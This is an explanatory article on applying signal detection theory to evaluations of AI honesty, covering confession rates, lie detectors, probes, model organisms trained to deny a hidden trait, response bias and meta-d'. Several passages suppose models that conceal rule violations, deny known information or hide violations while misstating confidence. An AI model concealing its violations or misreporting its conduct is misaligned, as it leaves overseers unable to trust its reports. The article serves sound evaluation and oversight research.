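# Separating Response Bias from Discrimination in Evaluations of AI Honesty and Confession

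## Why a high confession rate does not show honesty

An overseer, such as a developer, an outside auditor or another program, may ask a language model whether it followed its instructions or whether something it said earlier was false. A *self-report* is any statement the model makes about its own conduct, knowledge or internal state, and a *confession* is a self-report that it broke an instruction, lied or fell short. To gauge a model's honesty, researchers can collect cases in which it broke a rule and count how often it admits this. The resulting percentage depends on both *discrimination*, how well the reports separate cases where the model broke a rule from cases where it did not, and *response bias*, a general leaning towards one answer whatever the truth. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to yes/no decisions since the 1950s, measures the two separately, with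 d′ for discrimination and another measure for the criterion, the amount of evidence at which a responder switches from no to yes.

Suppose two models, A and B, each confess in 90% of the cases in which they broke a rule. When they have broken no rule, A confesses in 5% of cases and B in 85%. A test that contains only violations would give them the same score. But suppose an overseer reviewing a single run thinks there is a 50% chance that the model broke a rule. A confession from A raises that probability to 95%, because A is 18 times as likely to confess when it has broken a rule as when it hasn't (90% divided by 5%). A confession from B raises it only to 51%, because B is almost as likely to confess when it has broken no rule (85%) as when it has (90%).

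Memory researchers have the same problem. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes someone who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and answers "yes, I saw this one" every time. The score is 100%, but this person may have an excellent memory or may remember nothing and say yes to any face. Including 25 new faces in the test distinguishes these cases, because someone who always says yes now gets half the answers wrong. Wixted adds that researchers still run tests with only the old faces surprisingly often. In a test of confessions, runs in which the model did nothing wrong serve as the new faces.

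### Three kinds of honesty evaluation

Separating response bias from discrimination matters in three kinds of evaluation, one of which is self-reports such as confessions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer, on request, with a separate report on whether the answer complied with the instructions.

Instead of relying on the model's own account, other researchers build a classifier that judges whether the model lied. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares four such lie detectors. One was a second language model that read the first one's written reasoning. Two were probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activations, and the last used the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers. Here, flagging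 an answer as a lie counts as a "yes", and a detector that flags every answer will catch every lie, so the researchers also needed honest answers. They trained some models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. A model deliberately given a known hidden behaviour to test detection methods is called a *model organism*. They asked these models about the user's gender, and also about things the models had not been trained to hide, such as the user's age or hair colour. A *control question* is a yes/no question of this second kind, asked under the same conditions as the test question, whose true answer is "no".

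In the third kind, a model rates its confidence in a judgment, and response bias can make the model look worse than it is. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) showed four commercial models short German chat messages and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages themselves, but GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. These answers alone suggest that neither model can recognise its own writing. However, Opus 4.6's confidence ratings contained much of the information needed to tell AI messages from human ones, despite its strong bias towards answering "human". Given a random AI message and a random human message, its ratings ranked the AI message as more likely to be AI-written between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt (50% would be chance). Response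 bias cannot explain the results of the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose ratings ranked the AI message higher only 20% to 34% of the time, well below chance. As Laubrock points out, a bias towards "human" shifts the answers to all texts alike and cannot reverse their order.

### Four outcomes, and two ways to count them

Every test of these kinds that ends in a yes or a no has four possible outcomes.

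| | Model confesses, or detector fires | Model does not confess, or detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilty case** (the model broke the rule or lied) | Hit | Miss |
| **Innocent case** (it did not) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the number of hits divided by the number of guilty cases. The *false-alarm rate* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of innocent cases; for confessions it is also called the false-confession rate. Each rate is calculated from one row of the table. Models A and B both have a hit rate of 90%, but A's false-alarm rate is 5% and B's is 85%, so a report that gives only the hit rate omits the difference between them.

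A share of all cases is a different quantity, and the two are easy to mix up because both come as percentages with the same labels. OpenAI put the probability of "false negatives" at 4.4%, averaged over evaluations meant to induce misbehaviour, and defined a false negative as a case in which the model did not comply and then did not confess. That is the top right-hand cell divided by the whole table. The miss rate among guilty cases is

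$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{share of all cases that are misses}}{\text{share of all cases that are guilty}}$$

If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, a score of 4.4% of all cases would mean that it failed to confess to 8.8% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of cases, it would have failed to confess to 44%. A model that misbehaved in 4.4% of cases and never confessed would also score 4.4%, while one that confessed every time would score 0%. OpenAI published a chart with all four outcomes for each dataset, and tests built to provoke violations presumably produced many of them, so the true miss rate is probably far below the worst of these values. However, readers cannot calculate it from the 4.4% alone.

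### What a confession is worth when violations are rare

The even odds in the opening example flattered both models. In ordinary use most runs contain no violation, and a confession then has to be weighed against a large number of innocent cases. Bayes' rule gives the result. With $h$ for the hit rate, $f$ for the false-alarm rate and $b$ for the base rate, the share of all cases that are guilty,

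$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{confession}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1% of 10,000 runs, which makes 100 guilty runs and 9,900 innocent ones. Model A confesses in 90 of the guilty runs and in 5% of the innocent ones, which is 495. Of its 585 confessions, 15% are true. Model B confesses 8,505 times, and 1.06% of those confessions are true, against the 1% that the overseer would have assumed without asking. The same calculation at other base rates gives:

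| Share of runs with a violation | Model A's confessions that are true | Model B's confessions that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 51% |
| 10% | 67% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 1.06% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.11% |

So even Model A, which discriminates well, produces mostly false confessions when violations are rare. Its confessions can still be useful, since 585 runs are far fewer to check than 10,000 and include 90 of the 100 violations. Even if Model A confessed to every violation, the proportion of confessions that are true at a 1% base rate would rise only from 15% to 17%. To make a confession more likely true than false, its developers would have to lower the false-confession rate from 5% to about 0.9%. The false-confession rate therefore matters most when violations are rare, and a test made up only of violations cannot measure it.

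A model's false-confession rate could also be well above 5%, because models may be poor at reporting their own traits. Cooney and colleagues found introspection to be unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that many model organisms are built on. A model might, for example, wrongly confess on 20% of the questions about traits it does not have. If 1% of all questions concerned a real trait, and the model admitted every one of those, only about one in twenty of its confessions would be true.

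### Yes-saying in people and in models

Survey researchers have known for decades that people tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which they call *acquiescence*. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the effect and mentions one possible cause, reluctance to contradict the presumed authority behind a questionnaire. The standard precaution is to ask about the same thing in both directions. Someone who agrees with "I worry about things" ought to disagree with "I keep my cool", so agreeing with both probably reflects acquiescence.

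Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a 300-item personality questionnaire built in this way and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the worry-type items agreed less with the calm-type items (a correlation of −0.82), but models that gave high numbers to one set tended to give high numbers to the other (+0.68). Five models gave the same number for every item. Response bias, which is unrelated to the content of the questions, accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between the models' self-reports, depending on the trait, and for 9% to 16% of the differences between people's. It was weaker in the commercial models than in the open ones but did not disappear.

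In Braun's tests on English questions, models leaned towards "no", although training on human writing and rewards for being agreeable might be expected to make them lean towards "yes". He took questions about legal texts in which the model chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and rephrased them as yes/no questions in which "no" meant the second option. Across five models, the number of answers equivalent to the second option rose by between 31% and 203%. GPT-4o went from 1,265 such answers out of 3,394 to 2,145. When the question became "Do you disagree that ...?", so that "no" meant the first option, four of the five models still said "no" more often than they had originally chosen the second option, so they favoured the word regardless of its meaning. In German and Polish he found no consistent direction. A bias towards "no" would lower a model's confession rate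 if the question were "Did you break the rule?" and raise it if the question were "Did you follow the rule?"

Other models do lean towards yes. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether simple conclusions about what is probable follow from a premise, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. For questions without a negation, some of their results closely resemble the imaginary pair.

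| Model | Says yes when the conclusion follows | Says yes when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 11.3% |

Judged by the middle column alone, Alibaba's tiny Qwen model is the best of the five at logic. But it also said yes in 84% of cases when asked whether a valid conclusion *fails* to hold, so it often affirmed both a statement and its denial. To catch this, Hasan and colleagues compute each model's accuracy separately on questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, then use the lower of the two as its score. Random guessing would score 50%, and only 9 of the 29 models did better.

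Reversing the question does not always expose a model's bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it, then measured their bias towards no or yes on a scale from −1 to +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, close to the maximum bias towards "no", while GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost neutral at −0.08. But when neutral labels such as A and B replaced the words yes and no, Luna favoured the affirmative verdict by +0.42, more than any other model tested, and Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no bias. It therefore seems unsafe to measure a model's bias on one kind of question and subtract it from results on another. To find out how readily a model confesses, an evaluator has to put innocent cases through the same confession prompt.

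Training can also change a model's bias towards one answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 leaned strongly towards "no" on moral dilemmas, while the version without that tuning did not. *RBCorr* (2026) measured how evenly models spread their answers across the options on ordinary benchmarks, and found that instruction-tuned versions were usually less biased than the base models. The tasks differ, so both results may well hold. A developer who trains a model to be more forthcoming may also be changing how readily it says yes.

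Suppose a model confessed to 50% of its violations before training and confesses to 90% afterwards. It may have become better at distinguishing runs with violations from runs without them, or it may now confess more often whether or not it committed a violation. The higher confession rate alone doesn't show which change occurred. An overseer might accept the second change too if missing a violation would be very harmful, but it produces more false confessions. Interpreting any change in a confession or detection rate therefore requires checking whether discrimination has changed or only the tendency to answer yes.

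## Measuring discrimination and bias separately

Signal detection theory assumes that a responder has only noisy evidence about the truth and answers yes when that evidence is strong enough. For a model asked whether it broke a rule, the evidence could be anything in the transcript or in its internal activations that makes a confession more likely. Guilty runs produce stronger evidence on average, but a borderline violation may produce little and an innocent run that resembles a violation may produce a lot, so the distributions of evidence strength for guilty and innocent runs overlap.

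Innocent and guilty cases can be drawn as two bell curves on the same line, with the innocent cases on the left. The criterion is a point on that line, and every case to the right of it is judged guilty. The hit rate is the share of the guilty curve beyond the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the innocent curve beyond it. Moving the criterion to the left raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that only reducing the overlap between the curves can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate together. In one of their examples, the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing mock jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. Rewards for confessing could similarly move a model's criterion.

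### The two formulas

In the simplest version both curves are normal and equally wide. Take their standard deviation as the unit, put the centre of the innocent curve at 0 and the centre of the guilty curve at $d'$, and put the criterion at $k$. The function $z$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations: $z(0.50)$ is 0, $z(0.80)$ is 0.84 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28. Writing $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, the picture gives $z(F) = -k$ and $z(H) = d' - k$. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion. Averaging them and changing the sign gives $k - d'/2$, the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves. So

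$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The imaginary models A and B both confess to 90% of their violations, but their false-confession rates differ. A's rate is 5%, which gives a d′ of 2.93 and a c of 0.18. B's rate is 85%, which gives a d′ of 0.25 and a c of −1.16, so B barely discriminates and is strongly biased towards confessing.

The same formulas work for any yes/no behaviour. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when language models act, counting an action as a hit if the model should have acted and a false alarm if it should not have. Readers comparing values of c should check its sign, because some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula. Wixted leaves it out in his tables, although in his text a bias towards yes has a negative c.

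### What happens when only the criterion moves

A model that confesses in 80% of guilty cases and 10% of innocent ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and a c of 0.22, a slight bias towards not confessing. If a new prompt makes the model more willing to confess without changing the evidence, d′ stays at 2.12 and the hit rate follows from the false-alarm rate through $z(H) = 2.12 + z(F)$. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, $z(H)$ is 2.12 − 0.52 = 1.60, which corresponds to a hit rate of 94.5%.

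| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | c | Balanced accuracy | Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52.8% | 0.99 | 75.4% | 26 |
| 10% | 80.0% | 0.22 | 85.0% | 8.0 |
| 30% | 94.5% | −0.54 | 82.3% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 98.3% | −1.06 | 74.2% | 2.0 |

All four rows have the same d′. Someone who looked only at hit rates would think the model had become much more honest between the second row and the last, while someone who looked at balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate) would think it had become worse. Balanced accuracy mixes discrimination with bias because it peaks when the criterion lies midway between the curves and falls as the criterion moves in either direction.

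A developer can raise the ratio in the last column, which measures how strong a confession is as evidence, just by making the model more reluctant to confess. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, describe the same problem in eyewitness research. Researchers had used the ratio to conclude that witnesses distinguish guilty from innocent suspects better when they see the people in a line-up one at a time. Later work found that the ratio confounds discrimination with bias and so could not support that conclusion.

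The ranking of language models in published results can also depend on the measure. In the logic test by Hasan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 had a balanced accuracy of 88% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 82%. But Sonnet 4.6 has the higher d′ when it is calculated from the same rates, at 2.89 against 2.36. Sonnet 4.6 also has a much stronger tendency to say yes, with a c of −1.07 against −0.06 for Opus 4.7. Its lead in d′ is fragile because its hit rate is very close to 100%, and a hit rate 1.8 points lower would have made the two d′ values equal. Still, whether Opus 4.7 ranks as better at this kind of logic depends on how the scoring treats a readiness to say yes.

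*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured how much changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, moves the criterion for refusals in 13 models. It counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm, and used the same requests with every system prompt. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in every model. At a d′ of 2.3, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 72% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Average d′ varied much less consistently, from 2.25 to 2.46 among the prompt types that differed reliably.

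### ROC curves and the area under them

An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. The four rows of the table are points on one such curve. If a responder cannot discriminate at all, its curve is the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Better discrimination bends the curve towards the top left corner, where the responder says yes to every guilty case and to no innocent case.

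*ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* explains that each way of scoring a single pair of rates implies a curve connecting all the pairs that get the same score. This curve is a straight line parallel to the diagonal for balanced accuracy and a symmetrical bow for d′. Choosing between the two measures therefore means assuming a shape for the real curve, and one pair of rates cannot test that assumption.

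An evaluator needs several points to find the shape. One way to get five is to ask the model to rate its answer from 1 ("I certainly did not break the rule") to 6 ("I certainly did"), then count only a 6 as a yes, then a 5 or 6, and so on down the scale. A probe or another detector with a continuous score gives far more points because any score can serve as the threshold.

Changing the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can change discrimination as well as the criterion. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three small open models answer factual questions at seven temperatures, and used the average log-probability of the words in an answer as the evidence that the answer was right. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest shifted the criterion, but it also raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, while the share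 of correct answers fell. A higher temperature changes which answers the model gives, and so changes the cases being evaluated. Confession rates at two temperatures therefore can't safely be treated as two points on the same ROC curve.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen innocent one. If the evidence for guilty and innocent cases follows normal curves of equal width, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the worked example, it is 0.93. AUROC is computed from the whole ROC curve, so it does not depend on where the responder puts its criterion. It therefore does not measure how the responder behaves in use, and a model whose ratings have an AUROC of 0.93 might still answer "no" every time.

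The usual way of calculating the area can let bias back in. Most software joins the measured points with straight lines, which cuts off the part of the area between the line and the true curve, and the size of that part depends on where the points lie. In simulations with a six-point scale, Levi and colleagues compared two conditions that had identical discrimination and a large difference in criterion. With 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, this version of AUROC reported a difference in discrimination in close to 100% of the simulated experiments. A detector with hundreds of distinct scores should suffer much less, because little area lies between neighbouring points. The extreme case is a plain yes/no answer, which gives one point between the two corners. The area is then

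$$\frac{1 + H - F}{2}$$

which is exactly the balanced accuracy. An AUROC calculated from yes/no answers would fall from 0.85 to 0.74 between the second and last rows of the table, although discrimination has not changed.

### When guilty cases vary more than innocent ones

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally in guilty and innocent cases. This seems unlikely for confessions, since violations can range from flagrant to barely arguable, while many innocent runs contain nothing suspicious. If the evidence varies more in guilty cases, d′ again depends on the criterion.

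*Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example in which the guilty curve (in their case, trials where a faint stimulus is present) is 1.5 times as wide as the other and its centre is 1.5 units higher. With a strict criterion, the hit rate is 63% and the false-alarm rate is 16%, giving a d′ of 1.33. With a lenient criterion, the rates are 95% and 84%, giving a d′ of 0.67, even though the evidence is the same. If the centres are only 0.5 units apart, the lenient criterion gives 84% for both rates and a d′ of zero, so a responder with some real discrimination appears to have none. The same error could arise when evaluating models that readily say yes.

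The remedy is to estimate the two widths from several points on the ROC curve. If the evidence is normal in both kinds of case, plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ gives a straight line, called the z-ROC, whose slope $s$ is the standard deviation of the innocent curve divided by that of the guilty curve. A slope of 1 means that they are equally wide. The corrected measure is

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\,[\,z(H) - s\,z(F)\,]$$

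which is the distance between the centres divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. In the first example $s$ is 2/3, and both the strict and the lenient criterion give a $d_a$ of 1.18. When $s$ is 1, $d_a$ is the same as d′.

Some evidence suggests that language models need this correction. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature. They were mostly between 0.52 and 0.84, which means that the evidence for correct answers varied roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as the evidence for wrong ones. (His printed formula for $d_a$ has $s$ in front of $z(H)$, which gives a different quantity, but the slopes do not depend on it.) These were small models answering factual questions, so the slopes may differ for confessions in a frontier model, but the results are a reason not to assume a slope of 1.

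Levi and colleagues tested the effect of the wrong assumption by simulating 1,962 kinds of memory experiment, 10,000 times each, in which two conditions differed only in bias. A sound measure should show a false difference in discrimination about 5% of the time. When one curve was 25% wider than the other, d′ showed a false difference in up to 100% of experiments, as did the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is balanced accuracy on another scale. Collecting more data made these errors more frequent, because a larger sample makes a spurious difference easier to detect, just as it does a real one. The error rate of $d_a$ stayed near 5% in most of the simulations with normal curves, but rose well above that when the curves were rectangular.

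d′ can still be useful despite these results. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, agrees that d′ from a single criterion depends on bias when the curves differ in width, but notes that many perception and memory experiments have shifted people's bias between conditions and found such measures unchanged. The problem is worst when the criteria lie far apart and the difference in d′ is small. It may affect Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, where the prompts that stressed answering had both the highest d′ and the strictest criterion. A wider curve for unsafe requests would produce this pattern even if no prompt affected discrimination.

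An evaluator with only one pair of rates per model can at least check how much the conclusion depends on $s$. If both models have the same slope, Sonnet 4.6 stays ahead of Opus 4.7 on the logic test at any slope below about 1.7. Models A and B don't require this check because they have the same hit rate and very different false-alarm rates, and no rising curve can pass through both points.

### Removing the yes/no question

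Forced choice avoids the criterion altogether. The evaluator shows the model two transcripts, says that exactly one contains a violation, and asks which. A model that compares the evidence from the two and picks the larger value gains nothing from a leaning towards yes, because the leaning adds the same amount to both sides. The difference between the two values has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the model chooses correctly whenever this difference is above zero, and

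$$\text{proportion correct} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This is the same expression as for AUROC, since both compare a random guilty case with a random innocent one. Model A would choose correctly 98% of the time and model B 57% of the time. The same principle applies with more alternatives, and guessing among $m$ of them is correct $1/m$ of the time.

Forced choice does let in a different bias, towards one of the positions or labels. Stanislaw and Todorov state the formula only for responders who favour none of the alternatives in advance, and language models often do favour one. Putting the violation first in half of the pairs stops a model from profiting by such a preference, but the preference still lowers the score. With a d′ of 2.12, a pull towards the first transcript worth two standard deviations would reduce the proportion correct from 93% to 77%. The evaluator can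 correct for this by treating "the first one" as the yes answer. Let $H_1$ be how often the model says "first" when the violation is first, and $F_1$ how often it says so when the violation is second. Then

$$d' = \frac{z(H_1) - z(F_1)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which gives 2.12 again.

The pairs must also be hard enough to keep accuracy well below 100%. When Cacioli gave his models factual questions with four possible answers, the two chat-tuned models chose correctly 97.5% and 94.5% of the time. Near the maximum, a small change in accuracy produces a large change in d′, so the results could not confirm the estimates from his ROC curves. A more fundamental limitation is that forced choice measures only whether a model can pick out a violation when told that there is one. An overseer also needs to know whether the model will confess after a single run, which only the yes/no question measures.

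### Small samples

Safety evaluations often have few guilty or innocent cases, and a rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes $z$ infinite. A common solution is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each of the four cells in the table of outcomes:

$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{guilty cases} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false alarms} + 0.5}{\text{innocent cases} + 1}$$

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared this log-linear correction with the other common method, which replaces only rates of 0 and 1, with $1/(2N)$ and $1 - 1/(2N)$ for $N$ cases. In his simulations the log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true d′. Their average was always too low, while the other method's could be too low or too high. For example, with a true d′ of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear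 correction and 3.12 with the other method. Both methods did much worse for responders who said yes to nearly everything, so they would tend to understate the discrimination of a model that confesses very readily.

A corrected d′ also depends on the number of cases. Suppose a model confesses in all 20 guilty cases and none of 20 innocent ones. The corrected rates are 97.6% and 2.4%, and d′ is 3.96. With 200 cases of each kind, the same perfect record gives a d′ of 5.62. A difference in d′ between near-perfect models may therefore reflect only the number of cases used to test each one. Wixted takes many extreme rates as a sign that the experiment needs fixing, for instance because it is too easy.

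Unequal numbers of guilty and innocent cases cause a worse problem. Suppose a model denies everything in 100 guilty cases and 1,000 innocent ones. The correction changes its two confession rates from zero to 0.50% and 0.05%, so d′ is 0.71. The model's answers carry no information, but it appears to discriminate because the test had more innocent cases. Using equal numbers avoids this, and publishing the four raw counts lets readers notice it.

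A model that makes no false confessions in a test may still have a false-confession rate above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent innocent runs is $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. This "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit on the rate at about 15% after 20 clean runs, 6% after 50 and 1% after 300. When 1% of runs contain a violation, model A needs a rate of 0.9% or lower, and showing that it had reached this would take about 330 clean runs. Repeating one prompt 330 times would not be enough, because the runs would not be independent.

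### What a report conveys and what a model knows

All of these measures describe how closely the answers follow the truth. A violation affects the answer only if the model registers it, that information reaches the answer, and the model does not withhold it. Failure at any of these points can reduce d′ to zero.

A model may have perfect information about whether it broke the rule and still always deny it. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are then both zero, and the d′ of its reports is zero by convention, as it is for a model that has no such information and always says no. In fact, the two rates don't determine d′, because an extremely strict criterion would produce the same zeros whatever the distance between the curves.

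A model that conceals selectively can have a negative d′. For example, if it admits 5% of its real violations but wrongly confesses in 20% of innocent cases because it misreads what it did, its d′ is −0.80. Negative values can also arise by chance in a small sample or, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, when responders mix up the two answers. A model might do this if it misread "Did you follow the rule?" as asking whether it broke the rule. But if d′ is clearly negative in a large sample and the wording isn't the cause, the answers must depend on something that distinguishes guilty cases from innocent ones.

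An inconsistent criterion also lowers d′. *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* makes this point about memory tests, where a d′ calculated from hits and false alarms reflects both noise in the memories and variation in where people put their criterion. Suppose an evaluator asks for confessions with two prompts, and one produces the rates in the second row of the table above (80% and 10%) while the other produces those in the last row (98.3% and 50%). Each prompt has a d′ of 2.12, but pooling the answers gives rates of 89% and 30% and a d′ of 1.76. Evaluators should therefore calculate d′ for each prompt before averaging.

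Laubrock measured the gap between information and answers directly by comparing models' answers with what a probe could read from their activations. He tested six open models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, on whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. Probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several untuned models did not reflect that information, and the later training largely corrected this. The same training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether a human or an AI had written a text, although probes could still separate the two kinds of text well. In a further experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data. The answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became systematically wrong on chat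 messages. Probe results for the texts themselves changed little, so the training had mainly altered how the model used the information it represented.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain a distinction, but not that the model can act on it or report it, which is what matters for honesty. Simple classifiers based on short sequences of words could also tell the AI texts from the human ones, so the information was in the texts for any sufficiently good classifier to find. Confidence ratings do not establish what the model knows either, because a model that hides a violation can also misstate its confidence. This applies whether the evaluator analyses the ratings with AUROC or with meta-d′, which measures how well a responder's confidence tracks the correctness of its own answers. A d′ near zero could therefore reflect ignorance, blanket denial, or a mixture of honest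 and reversed answers that cancel out.

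## Judging one's own answers: type-2 analysis and meta-d'

When a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, it makes two judgments. The answer is a *type-1 judgment*, which is about the world, for example that a film review is positive. The confidence rating is a *type-2 judgment*, which is about whether the answer is right. Signal detection theory can treat the rating as another detection task, with right answers in place of guilty cases and wrong answers in place of innocent ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, name the four outcomes as follows.

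| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Type-2 hit | Type-2 miss |
| **Wrong answer** | Type-2 false alarm | Type-2 correct rejection |

The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence. A model that is always confident scores 100% on both, so its confidence can't help anyone tell which answers to trust. A confidence scale with several levels gives several pairs of rates, which form an ROC curve. The area under this curve, the type-2 AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer came with more confidence than a random wrong one. It does not depend on how confident the model is overall, so it is separate from calibration, which is whether answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

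### Why better answers make confidence look better

Type-2 rates depend on how good the model is at the type-1 task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses on a two-choice task. Half of the guesses are right by luck, and no confidence rating can separate them from the wrong ones because nothing distinguishes the two. Galvin and colleagues worked out the general case in 2003. If the evidence follows normal curves of known width, the type-1 d′ and criterion determine the best type-2 ROC curve a responder can achieve.

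Consider an ideal responder that has to say whether reviews are positive or negative. The two curves are equally wide, its criterion lies midway between them, and it reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one standard deviation from the criterion on either side. Its type-2 rates are then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - 1)}{\Phi(d'/2)}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - 1)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}$$

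With a d′ of 2, the model answers correctly 84% of the time and is confident about 59% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones, which gives a type-2 AUROC of 0.80. With a d′ of 1, it answers correctly 69% of the time and is confident about 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.66. It follows the same rule and uses all its evidence in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the reviews. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), some methods for studying confidence in large reasoning models do not address this problem.

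The ordinary formula for d′ is also unsuitable for type-2 rates, because it assumes two normal curves, while the evidence behind right and wrong answers consists of normal curves cut off at the criterion. For the ideal responder with a d′ of 2, this "type-2 d′" is 0.97 if it reports confidence from a quarter of a standard deviation onwards, and 1.50 if it does so only from two standard deviations. A model that only became more cautious about reporting confidence would therefore appear to have gained self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses type-2 d′ as its main measure of a training method called ESMA. It also reports type-2 AUROC, which rose to about 0.75 for every model size. This is better evidence because a general change in confidence does not affect it, although a change in the accuracy of the answers still would.

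Type-2 measures also require incorrect answers, and strong models may give few. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compares five GPT models on 108 forced-choice trials. GPT-4.1-mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1-nano (96.3% versus 94.4%) but had a lower type-2 AUROC (0.79 versus 0.87). The two models made only four and six errors, respectively, so different ratings on one or two questions could have reversed their AUROC ranking. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its type-2 AUROC was undefined.

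Pooling different kinds of question can be misleading too. In an experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether items came from a "perceived" or an "imagined" source. Every model was right about all the imagined items but gave those answers lower confidence ratings than its answers about perceived items. A type-2 AUROC computed over all items would have mixed this difference between item types with the models' ability to notice their errors.

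### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

Maniscalco and Lau proposed a correction in 2012. They ask what d′ an ideal responder would need to produce the real responder's confidence ratings, and call the result *meta-d′*. It is in the same units as d′, so the two can be compared directly.

Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 and no bias, and is confident about 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. An ideal responder with the same d′ that was also confident about 45% of its right answers would be confident about only 6% of its wrong ones, so the model's ratings are worse than its evidence allows. The model's rates match those of the ideal responder with a d′ of 1 in the example above, so its meta-d′ is 1. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the *M-ratio*, which is 0.5 here.

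One pair of rates is enough to determine meta-d′ in theory, because the ideal curves for different values of d′ never cross. With a longer rating scale, software finds the meta-d′ that best fits all the pairs. An M-ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. It can exceed 1 if the ratings draw on something the answers did not, such as a second look at the question. An M-ratio below 1 is not enough to identify the cause of the loss, because extra noise in the evidence and an inconsistent standard for "confident" both lower it, as Fleming and Lau point out.

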